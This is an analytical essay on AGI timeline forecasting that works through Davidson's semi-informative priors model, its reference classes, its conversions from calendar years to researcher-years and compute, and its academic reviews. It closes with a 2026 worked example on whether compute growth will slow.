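In Davidson's central calendar-year case, N is 300, v is 1 and the start date is 1956. At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chances of failure for the next sixteen years multiply to 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%.

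If no AGI exists by the end of 2026, the number of failures rises to 70 and the chance for 2027 is 1/370. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%. This is lower than 4.2% almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. A sixteen-year forecast, to the end of 2042, still gives 4.2%.

The Pareto distribution with α = 1 gave 12.5% for the same ten years. Failure lowers both forecasts in the same way, but Davidson's forecaster behaves as if she had already seen about 370 years of failure instead of 70. Her median forecast is 369 more years, which would put AGI near the end of the 24th century. Davidson doesn't hold that view himself. His overall estimate of 8% by 2036 combines this calendar-year forecast with ones based on researcher-years and compute, which give higher chances.

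### What history suggests about the first-trial probability

To choose N, Davidson looks for *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He uses four, some pointing to high values and some to low ones, and says all the resulting arguments are fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
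| Ambitious goals of serious research fields | Eleven achievements, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in about 10,000 years | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Ten projects, few of them likely to succeed within a decade | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
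| Notable mathematical conjectures | Time from conjecture to solution | About 1/170 | Least |

The supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives the evidence for the class of ambitious research goals. The shortest case took 15 years. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. It took 69 years to get from no powered flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet, and 75 to get from physics without the electron to the standard model of particles and forces. The longest case is steam power, which took 148 years to go from the first commercial engine in 1712 to supplying 80% of America's power in 1860. The mean is 78 years.

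If AGI took about as long, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50, because with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N puts the median at N − 1 years. Davidson treats 1/50 as the optimistic end. His cautious estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. He says that AGI may be harder than anything on the list, that it may take thousands of specialised systems rather than one breakthrough, and that fields may do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal announced in advance.

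The list also contains only successes. It leaves out commercial fusion power, for example, which physicists had been working towards for decades. Davidson lowers his cautious estimate by a factor of three to allow for this. He thinks the bias is partly offset because a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still trying, and fields tend to abandon hopeless projects. But the factor of three is a guess, since he did not count the failures. He suggests improving on it by collecting the central aims of many fields and checking how many they achieved, or by collecting bold predictions about technology from 1850 to 1920 and checking how many came true.

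Another problem with the list is that many of its entries were not goals at the start. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write down the standard model. Other entries measure how long a technology took to spread after its invention. Davidson dates the solar panel from 1881 but counts until 2017, when solar supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. His internet entry runs from the first general-purpose computer to three billion users. Leaving out the failures makes AGI look easier than it is, whereas counting the time taken to spread makes it look harder, and it is hard to say which error is larger. I trust the list to show that a century is not an absurdly short time for a field to achieve something enormous, but not to distinguish 1/100 from 1/300.

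AGI would probably be a transformative technology, one that changes work and society enormously, and few inventions have done that. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the project, Davidson names two candidates, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest an annual chance of 1/5,000. But technology advances far faster now than it did in the Stone Age, so he assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This raises the current annual chance to about 1/130, which is an upper limit for AGI because the next transformative technology could be something else.

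The result here depends mostly on the adjustment for progress, and two cases are too few to test that adjustment. Davidson acknowledges that there may be no past development with as much impact as AGI would have. Technologies also belong to this class because of their effects, which are only a rough guide to how hard they were to invent.

If we give AGI a fair chance of success because a serious field is pursuing it, we should do the same for other technologies with serious fields behind them. Davidson counts ten potentially transformative ones in 2020. If each had a 1/100 chance a year, we should expect about one success a decade, before allowing for past failures, which seems too many to him. He caps the first-trial probability at 1/100 if we expect fewer than half a success in ten years, and at 1/300 if we expect fewer than a quarter. This is a good check in principle, but the count of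 ten and the expected number of successes are both judgements, and he gives the exact figures very little weight.

**Mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures take to resolve and found that an open one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Hisano and Sornette's estimate was about 1%. This reference class has the best data of the four, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI, and people are more likely to remember a conjecture that stayed open for a long time. The number is also an average over conjectures of different ages, but Davidson treats it as the chance in the first year, after which his formula lowers it.

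Davidson uses his judgement to combine the four classes into a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply. Immortality would point to a much lower probability.

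Judgements this coarse also can't distinguish between similar definitions of AGI. Someone forecasting a slightly easier milestone would look at the same four classes and could easily choose 1/300 again.

### Why seventy years of failure change so little

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. The table below uses one virtual success and a 1956 start, and the columns that use the end of 2026 assume no AGI by that date.

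| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Annual chance after 70 failures | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1/72 | 20% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1/120 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1/170 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/370 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1/1,070 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
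| 1/3,000 | 3% | 1/3,070 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Seventy years without AGI would greatly surprise a forecaster who used Laplace's rule, and would cut her annual chance of AGI from 1/2 to 1/72. A forecaster who started at 1/300 would have given an 81% chance in 1956 to there being no AGI by the end of 2026, so she has little reason to change her mind, and her annual chance falls by only a fifth. If she had started at 1/1,000, it would fall by less than a tenth.

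The common argument that AGI must be far off because people have failed to build it since the 1950s is weak. Those failures do rule out very high forecasts. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, the forecast for the ten years from 2027 can't exceed about 12.5%, whatever the first-trial probability. But a forecast as low as 1% requires an N of about 920, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take nine centuries. The low forecast would come mostly from that belief and very little from the failures.

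Failure has a larger effect on a forecaster who isn't sure which first-trial probability is right. Suppose that in 1956 she gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Failure through 2020 would be unlikely if 1/10 were right, so her weight on that value falls from a third to 7%, and her weight on 1/1,000 rises to 56%. Davidson calculates that this reweighting lowers her probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. If AGI still hasn't been built by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives 3.3%.

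A high first-trial probability would also lead someone who thinks AGI might be impossible to become much more confident that it is. If she started at 20%, by 2020 she would be at 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but at 67% with 1/10. Davidson finds the 67% figure implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

The other inputs matter less, at least while N is large. Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking how much a reasonable person would learn from failure. Suppose someone starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and sees fifty failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, her estimate falls to 1/600, which seems too much, since fifty failures aren't very surprising at 1/100. With ten, it barely changes, falling to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5, which gives 1/200, and 1, which gives 1/150. In the central case, choosing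 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the estimated chance in 2020 of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Moving the start date to 2000, around when people could first afford as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the chance to 0.22%. But that gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth or by growth in French income per person, a rough measure of technological progress. With these weights, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

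The start date matters much more when the first-trial probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, was 19% for a start in 2000 and 12% for a start in 1956. Someone who thinks AGI is fairly easy to build, but that serious work could not begin until computers were powerful enough, can therefore hold a high forecast despite the failures of the twentieth century.

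According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions. I think that's right. The formula is a sound way to work out what the assumptions imply, but a reader who rejects the historical comparisons has no reason to accept 2.6%. The guide mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly his chance of AGI by 2036; the first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.33%.

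### Objections to the trials

**The chance of success isn't constant.** The model gives 1957 a better chance of producing AGI than any later year, because AGI can first arrive in a later year only if every earlier year failed to produce it. That can't be right, since there was no time in 1957 to do the necessary work.

Davidson suggests that a forecaster who thinks the first ten years were hopeless could start the count in 1966, which raises the central forecast for the ten years starting in 2027 only from 2.6% to 2.7%. He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. These make early success much less likely, but after a few decades their annual chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided the forecaster doesn't assume how many achievements remain. A commenter discussing *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* on LessWrong makes the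 same defence, adding that the first-trial probability and the reference classes affect the forecast most anyway.

These replies deal with the slow start, but the chance of success could also rise because the field is growing. Researchers will do far more work in 2030 than they did in 1960. A model with one trial per calendar year cannot represent this growth, so Davidson also defines trials by researcher-years and compute.

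Another commenter in that discussion argued that the framework is useless because a "first trial" is meaningless. In the commenter's view, AI research had no clear first trial, nobody could give one a sensible probability, and even a sensible probability would be no guide to later trials.

The first half of this objection has a good answer, which is that nobody needs to picture a first trial, because 1/300 is another way of writing "a 25% chance in the first hundred years". If each trial is a month instead of a year and we keep that 25%, the first-trial probability becomes about 1/3,590, and the forecast for the ten years from 2027 is still 2.6%. Keeping the 25% fixed also avoids the problem with Laplace's rule, where changing the unit changed the early forecasts.

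The second half is harder to answer, because the framework does assume that one's initial beliefs about the first hundred years, updated only for the failures so far, determine what one should believe about the next ten. If early AI research was a different activity from today's, with different methods and a thousandth of the resources, its failures may be weak evidence about the present. A later start date would reduce their influence, but the forecaster still has to choose that date.

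**Davidson deliberately left visible AI progress out of his model.** In 2021 he thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, because AI was not close to running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research, and he doubted that it would get there within a few years. He also gave examples of other evidence the model omits. Expert surveys gave higher chances of general AI than he did, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's compute-based estimate was slightly higher than his. Long-run economic data could support either a higher or a lower forecast.

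Since then, AI has started doing parts of scientific research, so the abilities of current systems are no longer an obvious reason to lower the forecast. Treating 2.6% as a complete forecast for the next decade would ignore most of what people have learned about AI since 1956.

### The distribution without the trials

In Appendix 12 of his report, Davidson drops the trials altogether. With one virtual success, his model gives AGI the following chance, as seen from 1956, of first arriving in year n:

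(N − 1) / ((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)).

This is a case of the *beta-geometric distribution*. When N = 300, the chance is 1/300 for the first year and falls to about 1/1,200 by year 300. A forecaster can adopt this curve as her prior for the difficulty D, measured in years. If she then cuts off the first 70 years and rescales the rest, as in the threshold model, she gets the same 2.6% for the next ten years.

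This reading of the curve doesn't require each year to have the same chance of success, or any luck to be involved. But the story about repeated trials was the reason for choosing this curve, and without it, as Davidson recognises, there is no particular reason to prefer this curve to others.

He therefore argues that the choice of curve matters little. If two forecasters agree on how hard AGI seemed in 1956, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow, he expects their probabilities of AGI by 2036 to differ by less than a factor of two, whatever curves they use. To check part of this, he compared his curve with one that learns nothing from failure and with one that, viewed from 1956, gives every year the same probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the three curves gave 4.2%, 5.2% and 5.3%. With 1/100, they gave 8.9%, 15% and 16%, a spread only just within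 the factor of two.

Davidson says the argument is not conclusive. He considers one exception, a curve with a hump between 2020 and 2036, which would give a much higher forecast. He rejects it because he thinks it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to single out those years. That is true of someone who knows only the dates and the failures, but someone who expected AGI to arrive soon after computers matched the brain could have had a reason to expect such a hump.

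The curve also has a very long tail. With N = 300 and one virtual success, there is a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort, and with half a virtual success the chance is 12%. After enough failures the tail becomes a Pareto distribution with α equal to v. Near the start the curve is quite different from a Pareto, and Davidson thinks it should be. A Pareto gives the same chance of success in the second year, after one failure, as in the next thirty years, after thirty failures. He finds that absurd, because even before the first failure we had reasons to expect a long project.

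He lists the Lomax distribution among the alternatives he thinks his framework can't approximate. But when N is large, the chance of no AGI in the first n years is very nearly

(1 + n/(vN))^(−v),

and this *is* the Lomax distribution, a Pareto shifted so that it starts at zero. For N = 300, v = 1 and n = 70, it gives 81%, the same as the exact calculation. Davidson's framework is therefore closer to the scale-free priors than it first appears. It adds a time scale, vN, which says how long the project looked before it began, and once the years of failure greatly exceed that scale the forecast is the Pareto one again.

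The framework doesn't handle upper bounds well. Davidson gives the example of someone who knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 arithmetic operations and is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. If each factor of ten is a trial and there is one virtual success, the distribution's long tail pushes most of the probability towards the bottom of the range, so AGI is more than 50% likely by 10^23 and more than 75% likely by 10^29. Someone who has an upper bound should use a log-uniform distribution, as Cotton-Barratt does.

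### The academic reviews

Davidson published the report with three academic reviews and his replies. The reviews are mostly about whether it makes sense to describe this kind of uncertainty with one number, and none contains an alternative date.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser questioned whether AI research can be treated as a series of trials, the objection that Appendix 12 is meant to answer. They also thought the reported numbers were too precise. Davidson largely agrees about the precision. He usually gives two significant figures to make his tables easier to follow, but says that only the first means anything. He also credits them with a useful way to choose the number of virtual successes. A forecaster could be confident and use many virtual successes if AGI clearly belonged to one reference class whose members were all about equally hard, but she should use few because the possible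 classes give different estimates and their members vary a great deal.

The economist Robin Hanson begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about how such papers are written. He says a reader who trusts the authors can find the assumptions and conclusions of an ideal mathematical paper in its abstract and introduction, but has to search for them in a less ideal one. The published report puts its main inputs and results in a table near the beginning, but its reasons for the most important input, the first-trial probability of 1/300, are spread over four supplements.

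The computer scientist Joe Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, and its central estimate "probably as reasonable as any other", but he would not bet money on it. He doubted that Davidson had thought of all the relevant factors, and suggested ten clever people would come up with more. For instance, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another that seemed about to build AGI first. He also thought Davidson should have given more attention to the possibility of a series of breakthroughs, since the inputs would have to change after each one.

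Halpern's main objection is to the use of a single probability. We would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin we know is fair and to a coin we know nothing about, even though we know far more about the first. Davidson's framework represents this difference internally, because a known coin would have many virtual successes and an unknown one few, but the difference disappears when he reports one figure for 2036. Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions, give each a weight, and choose the action that minimises *weighted regret*, the amount by which one might fall short of the best available choice.

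Davidson's reply gives an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away in four of five equally weighted forecasts and near in the fifth. The expected value of investing is then 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. Someone who minimises their worst possible regret does invest, because investing leaves them at most 1 worse off than the better choice, while not investing could leave them 2 worse off.

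Davidson says he began with a single probability because it was the simplest version of the analysis. He says comparing decision rules would need a much larger project, with estimates of what each action is worth if AGI comes early or late. Halpern's point matters most for readers who want to act on the forecast. An average of 2.6% could come from five people who all say about 2.6%, or from four who say almost zero and one who says 13%, and the two groups might prepare for AGI quite differently.

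## Turning effort into dates with years, researchers and computing power

Davidson's calendar-year forecast does not account for how fast AI research is growing. A forecaster can account for this growth by measuring difficulty in researcher-years or compute, but must then forecast how fast those will accumulate.

### The chance per year depends on growth

If E(t) is the field's total effort up to date t, the chance of AGI by then is the posterior probability that the difficulty is no greater than E(t). The chance in any one year is roughly the hazard rate per unit of effort multiplied by the number of units the field adds that year.

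In the log-uniform case, the difficulty lies somewhere in the next W orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above present effort, and each order is equally likely. If effort grows by G orders a year, the field covers G/W of the range each year, so the chance of AGI within t years is Gt/W until the range runs out. With a range of ten orders and tenfold annual growth, each of the next ten years adds 10 percentage points to that chance. If effort doubles each year, which is about 0.3 orders, each year adds about 3 points.

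Those are the chances as seen from today. Each year that passes without AGI leaves less of the range, so the hazard rate rises. With tenfold growth, the rate rises from 10% in the first year to 20% in the sixth.

Under a Pareto belief about the effort required, the annual hazard rate stays constant if total effort grows by a fixed fraction g each year. The chance of still having no AGI after t years is then (1 + g)^(−αt). Each failure makes the next researcher-year less likely to succeed, but the field adds just enough extra researcher-years to offset this.

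The chance of AGI depends heavily on how fast effort grows. After 70 years without AGI, a log-uniform distribution that stops at ten times the effort so far gave a 5.8% chance of AGI in the next ten years, assuming constant effort. If total effort grows by 11% a year instead, the chance is 45%. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the chance rises from 12.5% to 65%.

A forecaster who switches from years to researcher-years has to choose her upper bound again. If her bound was ten times the years so far, she meant to allow for centuries. At 11% annual growth, the field would reach ten times the researcher-years so far in 22 years.

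### Counting researchers

To switch from counting years to counting researchers, Davidson compares AI's growth with that of a typical research field. He takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he would keep his calendar-year forecast. He estimates that it grew about 11% a year, based on his preferred source, a count of peer-reviewed papers, so he counts one year of AI research as roughly two and a half ordinary years.

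The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (300 + 159 − 1 + 40),

or 8%, compared with 4% when every year counts once.

Both growth rates are uncertain. The estimates of AI's growth in Davidson's sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, depending on whether they counted papers, researchers or people at conferences. With 3% growth, his estimate would be 3.2%, below the calendar-year figure, and with 21% growth it would be 11%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% rather than 4.3%, the central estimate drops to 5.1%.

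### Why Davidson counts percentages

A trial here is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, which might take a young field a few weeks and a stagnant one many years. Davidson has two reasons for defining trials this way instead of counting each researcher-year as one trial.

One comes from a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones, in which the rate of technological progress is

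δ × L × A^φ.

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if the exponent φ is positive and harder if it is negative. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is below 1. In that case, each 1% increase in total researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ = 0.5. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He makes this judgement because his uncertainty about the difficulty spans several orders of magnitude.

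His other reason is that counting absolute amounts of effort gives odd forecasts. When the field grows exponentially, later years contain far more trials than earlier ones, so the prior has a spike. It might make AGI much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, a strange thing to believe in 1956 about a problem nobody understands. And after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the forecaster would still consider AGI in the next year as likely as ever. This is the same constant hazard rate that a Pareto prior gives, so Davidson's objection also applies to anyone who puts a Pareto prior directly on researcher-years.

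The number of researchers can't grow forever, and once it levels off, each 1% increase in the total research done so far takes longer than the last. Counting effort in percentages can therefore produce very late dates. Davidson worked out a case in which the field grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays the same size, which gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. That is hard to take as a forecast about AI research, and amounts to a large probability that AGI never comes unless effort keeps growing.

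### Counting compute

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would rather have used the whole field's total, but that is harder to measure.

He estimates the chance per trial in several ways. One method compares compute with research. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over that period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The other methods use estimates of the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 under two assumptions about how much the largest training run will cost by then.

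| Source of the chance per trial | Largest run costs $100 million | Largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7% | 13% |
| Computation in a human lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
| Computation in evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15% | 29% |

In the log-uniform model, Davidson measures difficulty in FLOP, the arithmetic operations used in training. He assigns 20% probability to difficulties above the model's range and spreads the other 80% evenly over twenty orders of magnitude, or 4% each. Ruling out the orders of magnitude already tried raises that to about 4.5%. The largest training run of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost around $4.6 million, so a $100 million run would increase spending by 1.3 orders of magnitude. He expects cheaper computing to add two more. At 4.5% each, these 3.3 orders of magnitude give a 15% chance of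 general AI.

His central figure for compute, 15%, is the average of everything in the table. Part of the rise from 8% comes from the starting date rather than from compute itself, because half the weight is on models that ignore all failures before computers reached 10^21 FLOP. Without those models, the central figure would be 12%.

His spending assumptions are badly out of date. He considered about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, three and a third orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a conservative figure for 2036. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used nearly that much in 2025, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. If that run did not produce AGI, the log-uniform model now assigns a 5.2% probability to each further order of magnitude, because the failure has ruled out nearly six of the twenty.

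### Davidson's final estimate

The choice of unit matters almost as much as the first-trial probability. These are Davidson's estimates for 2036, with low and high cases that vary the first-trial probability and the growth forecasts together:

| Measure of effort | Low | Central | High | High, counting only failures since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
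| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low column hardly changes from row to row. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI was extremely hard doesn't become much more hopeful on hearing that the field is growing quickly.

Davidson combines the measures by giving each a weight, along with some weight on AGI being impossible. He then updates all these weights based on the failures to build AGI up to 2020, as he did with competing first-trial probabilities.

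| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest training run by 2036 | – | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

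He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition. The low and high cases are more extreme than they look, because each combines assumptions about several unrelated things that are all pessimistic or all optimistic.

The central case gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in the 16 years before 2036 and adds only 12 percentage points over the next 64 years. The yearly probability falls partly because of further failures to build AGI, but much of the fall comes from slower growth in inputs. Davidson assumes that after 2036 the number of AI researchers grows at about 4% a year instead of 11%, and that spending on the largest training run stops rising. In his 2021 forecast, AGI was therefore already most likely while inputs were growing fast, though he assumed that growth would be spread over a longer period than people now expect.

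### A worked example from the end of 2026

Both compute and algorithms have been improving. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplying the compute used in a training run by the gains from better algorithms, so if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same amount of compute counts double.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year and will probably reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without this lengthening, compute grows 3.6 times a year. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, estimates that better algorithms make compute go three times further each year. Combining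 the growth in compute with the better algorithms gives a factor of 10.7 a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster thinks AGI will need between 1 and 10^10 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. She expects effective compute to grow by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.3 a year after that.

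By the end of 2030 the field will have covered 4.12 of the ten orders, so the chance of AGI by then is 41%. It needs just under three more years to cover the 0.88 orders left before the median, which it reaches in late 2033. The 90% point is 4.88 orders beyond the 2030 level, and the field reaches it in early 2047.

The probability she assigns to each year falls from 10.3 percentage points to 3 when growth slows. If AGI has not arrived before a given year, the chance that it arrives that year falls from 15% in 2030 to 5% in 2031, then rises to 9% in 2040 as less of the range remains.

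| Width of the range | When growth slows | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders | End of 2030 | 69% | 2029 | 2035 |
| 10 orders | End of 2028 | 27% | 2038 | 2052 |
| 10 orders | End of 2030 | 41% | 2033 | 2047 |
| 10 orders | End of 2032 | 41% | 2031 | 2042 |
| 10 orders | Never | 41% | 2031 | 2035 |
| 20 orders | End of 2030 | 21% | 2050 | 2077 |

The width of the range affects the forecast more than any other assumption, and nobody has a good way to choose it. Widening it from ten orders of magnitude to twenty halves the near-term chance of general AI and makes the median date 17 years later. If growth slows two years earlier than assumed, the median moves five years later, but two extra years of fast growth bring it forward by only two.

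The example also assumes that AGI could arrive with the next increase in compute and is certain to arrive by the top of the range. A forecaster who doubts the first assumption should move probability out of the early 2030s, and one who doubts the second should put some above the top of the range.

### This decade or much later

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) summed up this kind of forecast as "this decade or bust". Compute in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, but he argued that this growth could not continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy available for training. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easier improvements. He added that "bust" was an exaggeration and that he meant only a lower probability per year. In an interview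 with Limitless (*Dwarkesh Patel*), he put the limit at 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

The phrase was already a heading in the 2024 essays of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as shown in Rose-Hulman's course slides *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). The argument also appeals to people with quite different forecasts. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, after the slowdown he predicted, while Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

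In the worked example, slower growth cuts the annual probability by 70% whatever the width of the range, so someone can accept the argument without knowing much about how hard AGI is, as long as they spread their probability fairly evenly over orders of magnitude. If they thought AGI would take between five and seven more orders of magnitude, they would see almost no chance of it arriving this decade, and the slowdown would only delay the date they already expected.

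### Is compute growth slowing?

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which together increase compute about fivefold a year. If spending stopped rising, compute would still grow by about half each year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude instead of 0.7.

Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

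The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the supply.

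Keeping up fourfold growth beyond that point would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year. This spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending by five of the largest cloud companies was already on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend increasingly on outside money.

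Electricity and chip factories also limit growth in computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%. AI already takes about half of the most advanced chip production, so it can't gain much more by taking capacity from phone chips. New factories need lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whose supply might allow chip output to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

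The evidence on individual sites is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the current record holder, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the trend continued, the record would be about 6 million by then, though another site may reach that level first.

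Patel is probably right that the present pace can't last, but when it will end is uncertain by several years. Epoch AI thinks the main trends can continue through 2030, whereas 80,000 Hours expects the turning point between 2028 and 2032. Companies have also published so little about their recent models that Epoch has few measurements of leading training runs after early 2025, so the fivefold trend, though well supported until then, is partly an assumption after that.

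Even if spending on new chips levelled off, companies would keep adding to the chips they already had, so computing power would still grow, but more slowly. That spreads the later part of the forecast over more years. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives slower growth in compute and labour as one reason why forecasts with later dates also have wider ranges.

The conversion formula treats growth in effort as fixed in advance, but that growth depends partly on how hard AGI is to build, because investors will spend more if AI seems close to replacing workers. In 2021, Davidson said that a $100 billion training run was plausible only if earlier systems had shown promise. By 80,000 Hours' count, revenue from leading AI models is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled every year since 2022. Four more years of that growth would bring it to $10 trillion, enough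 to pay for many power stations and chip factories. Growth in effort is therefore likely to last longest if AGI is fairly easy and to fade soonest if it is hard, which pushes the probability further towards the two ends of Patel's forecast.

### Could better algorithms take over?

The argument also depends on algorithmic progress slowing down. If compute growth fell to 50% a year after 2030 but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, which is a slowdown but hardly a "bust". In the worked example, the median would move from late 2033 to spring 2032, and the 90% point from 2047 to 2038.

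Algorithmic progress may slow for two reasons. Discoveries get harder to find, so a steady rate of progress has needed an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks that hiring at this pace will become difficult in the early 2030s. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of it slows algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an extreme form of this dependence, assuming that the length of task AI can complete grows strictly in proportion to the growth of compute. Applying this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, it finds that slower compute growth delays AI's ability to complete long tasks more than short ones. If effective compute followed the same rule in the worked example, it would grow by about 0.33 orders of magnitude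 a year after 2030, close to the 0.3 assumed there.

AI could do the research itself. In a reply to Patel's essay, an *AI 2027* co-author expected this to happen soon after AI became better than the best human programmers. He thought algorithmic progress would then speed up so much that AI able to learn on the job, which Patel expected around 2032, might arrive within the same year. He gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

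Aschenbrenner describes a more dramatic speedup, in which hundreds of millions of AGIs compress a decade of algorithmic progress, or more than five orders of magnitude, into a single year. This speedup happens after AGI is built, so it can't bring the date of AGI forward, which only systems that fall short of AGI can do.

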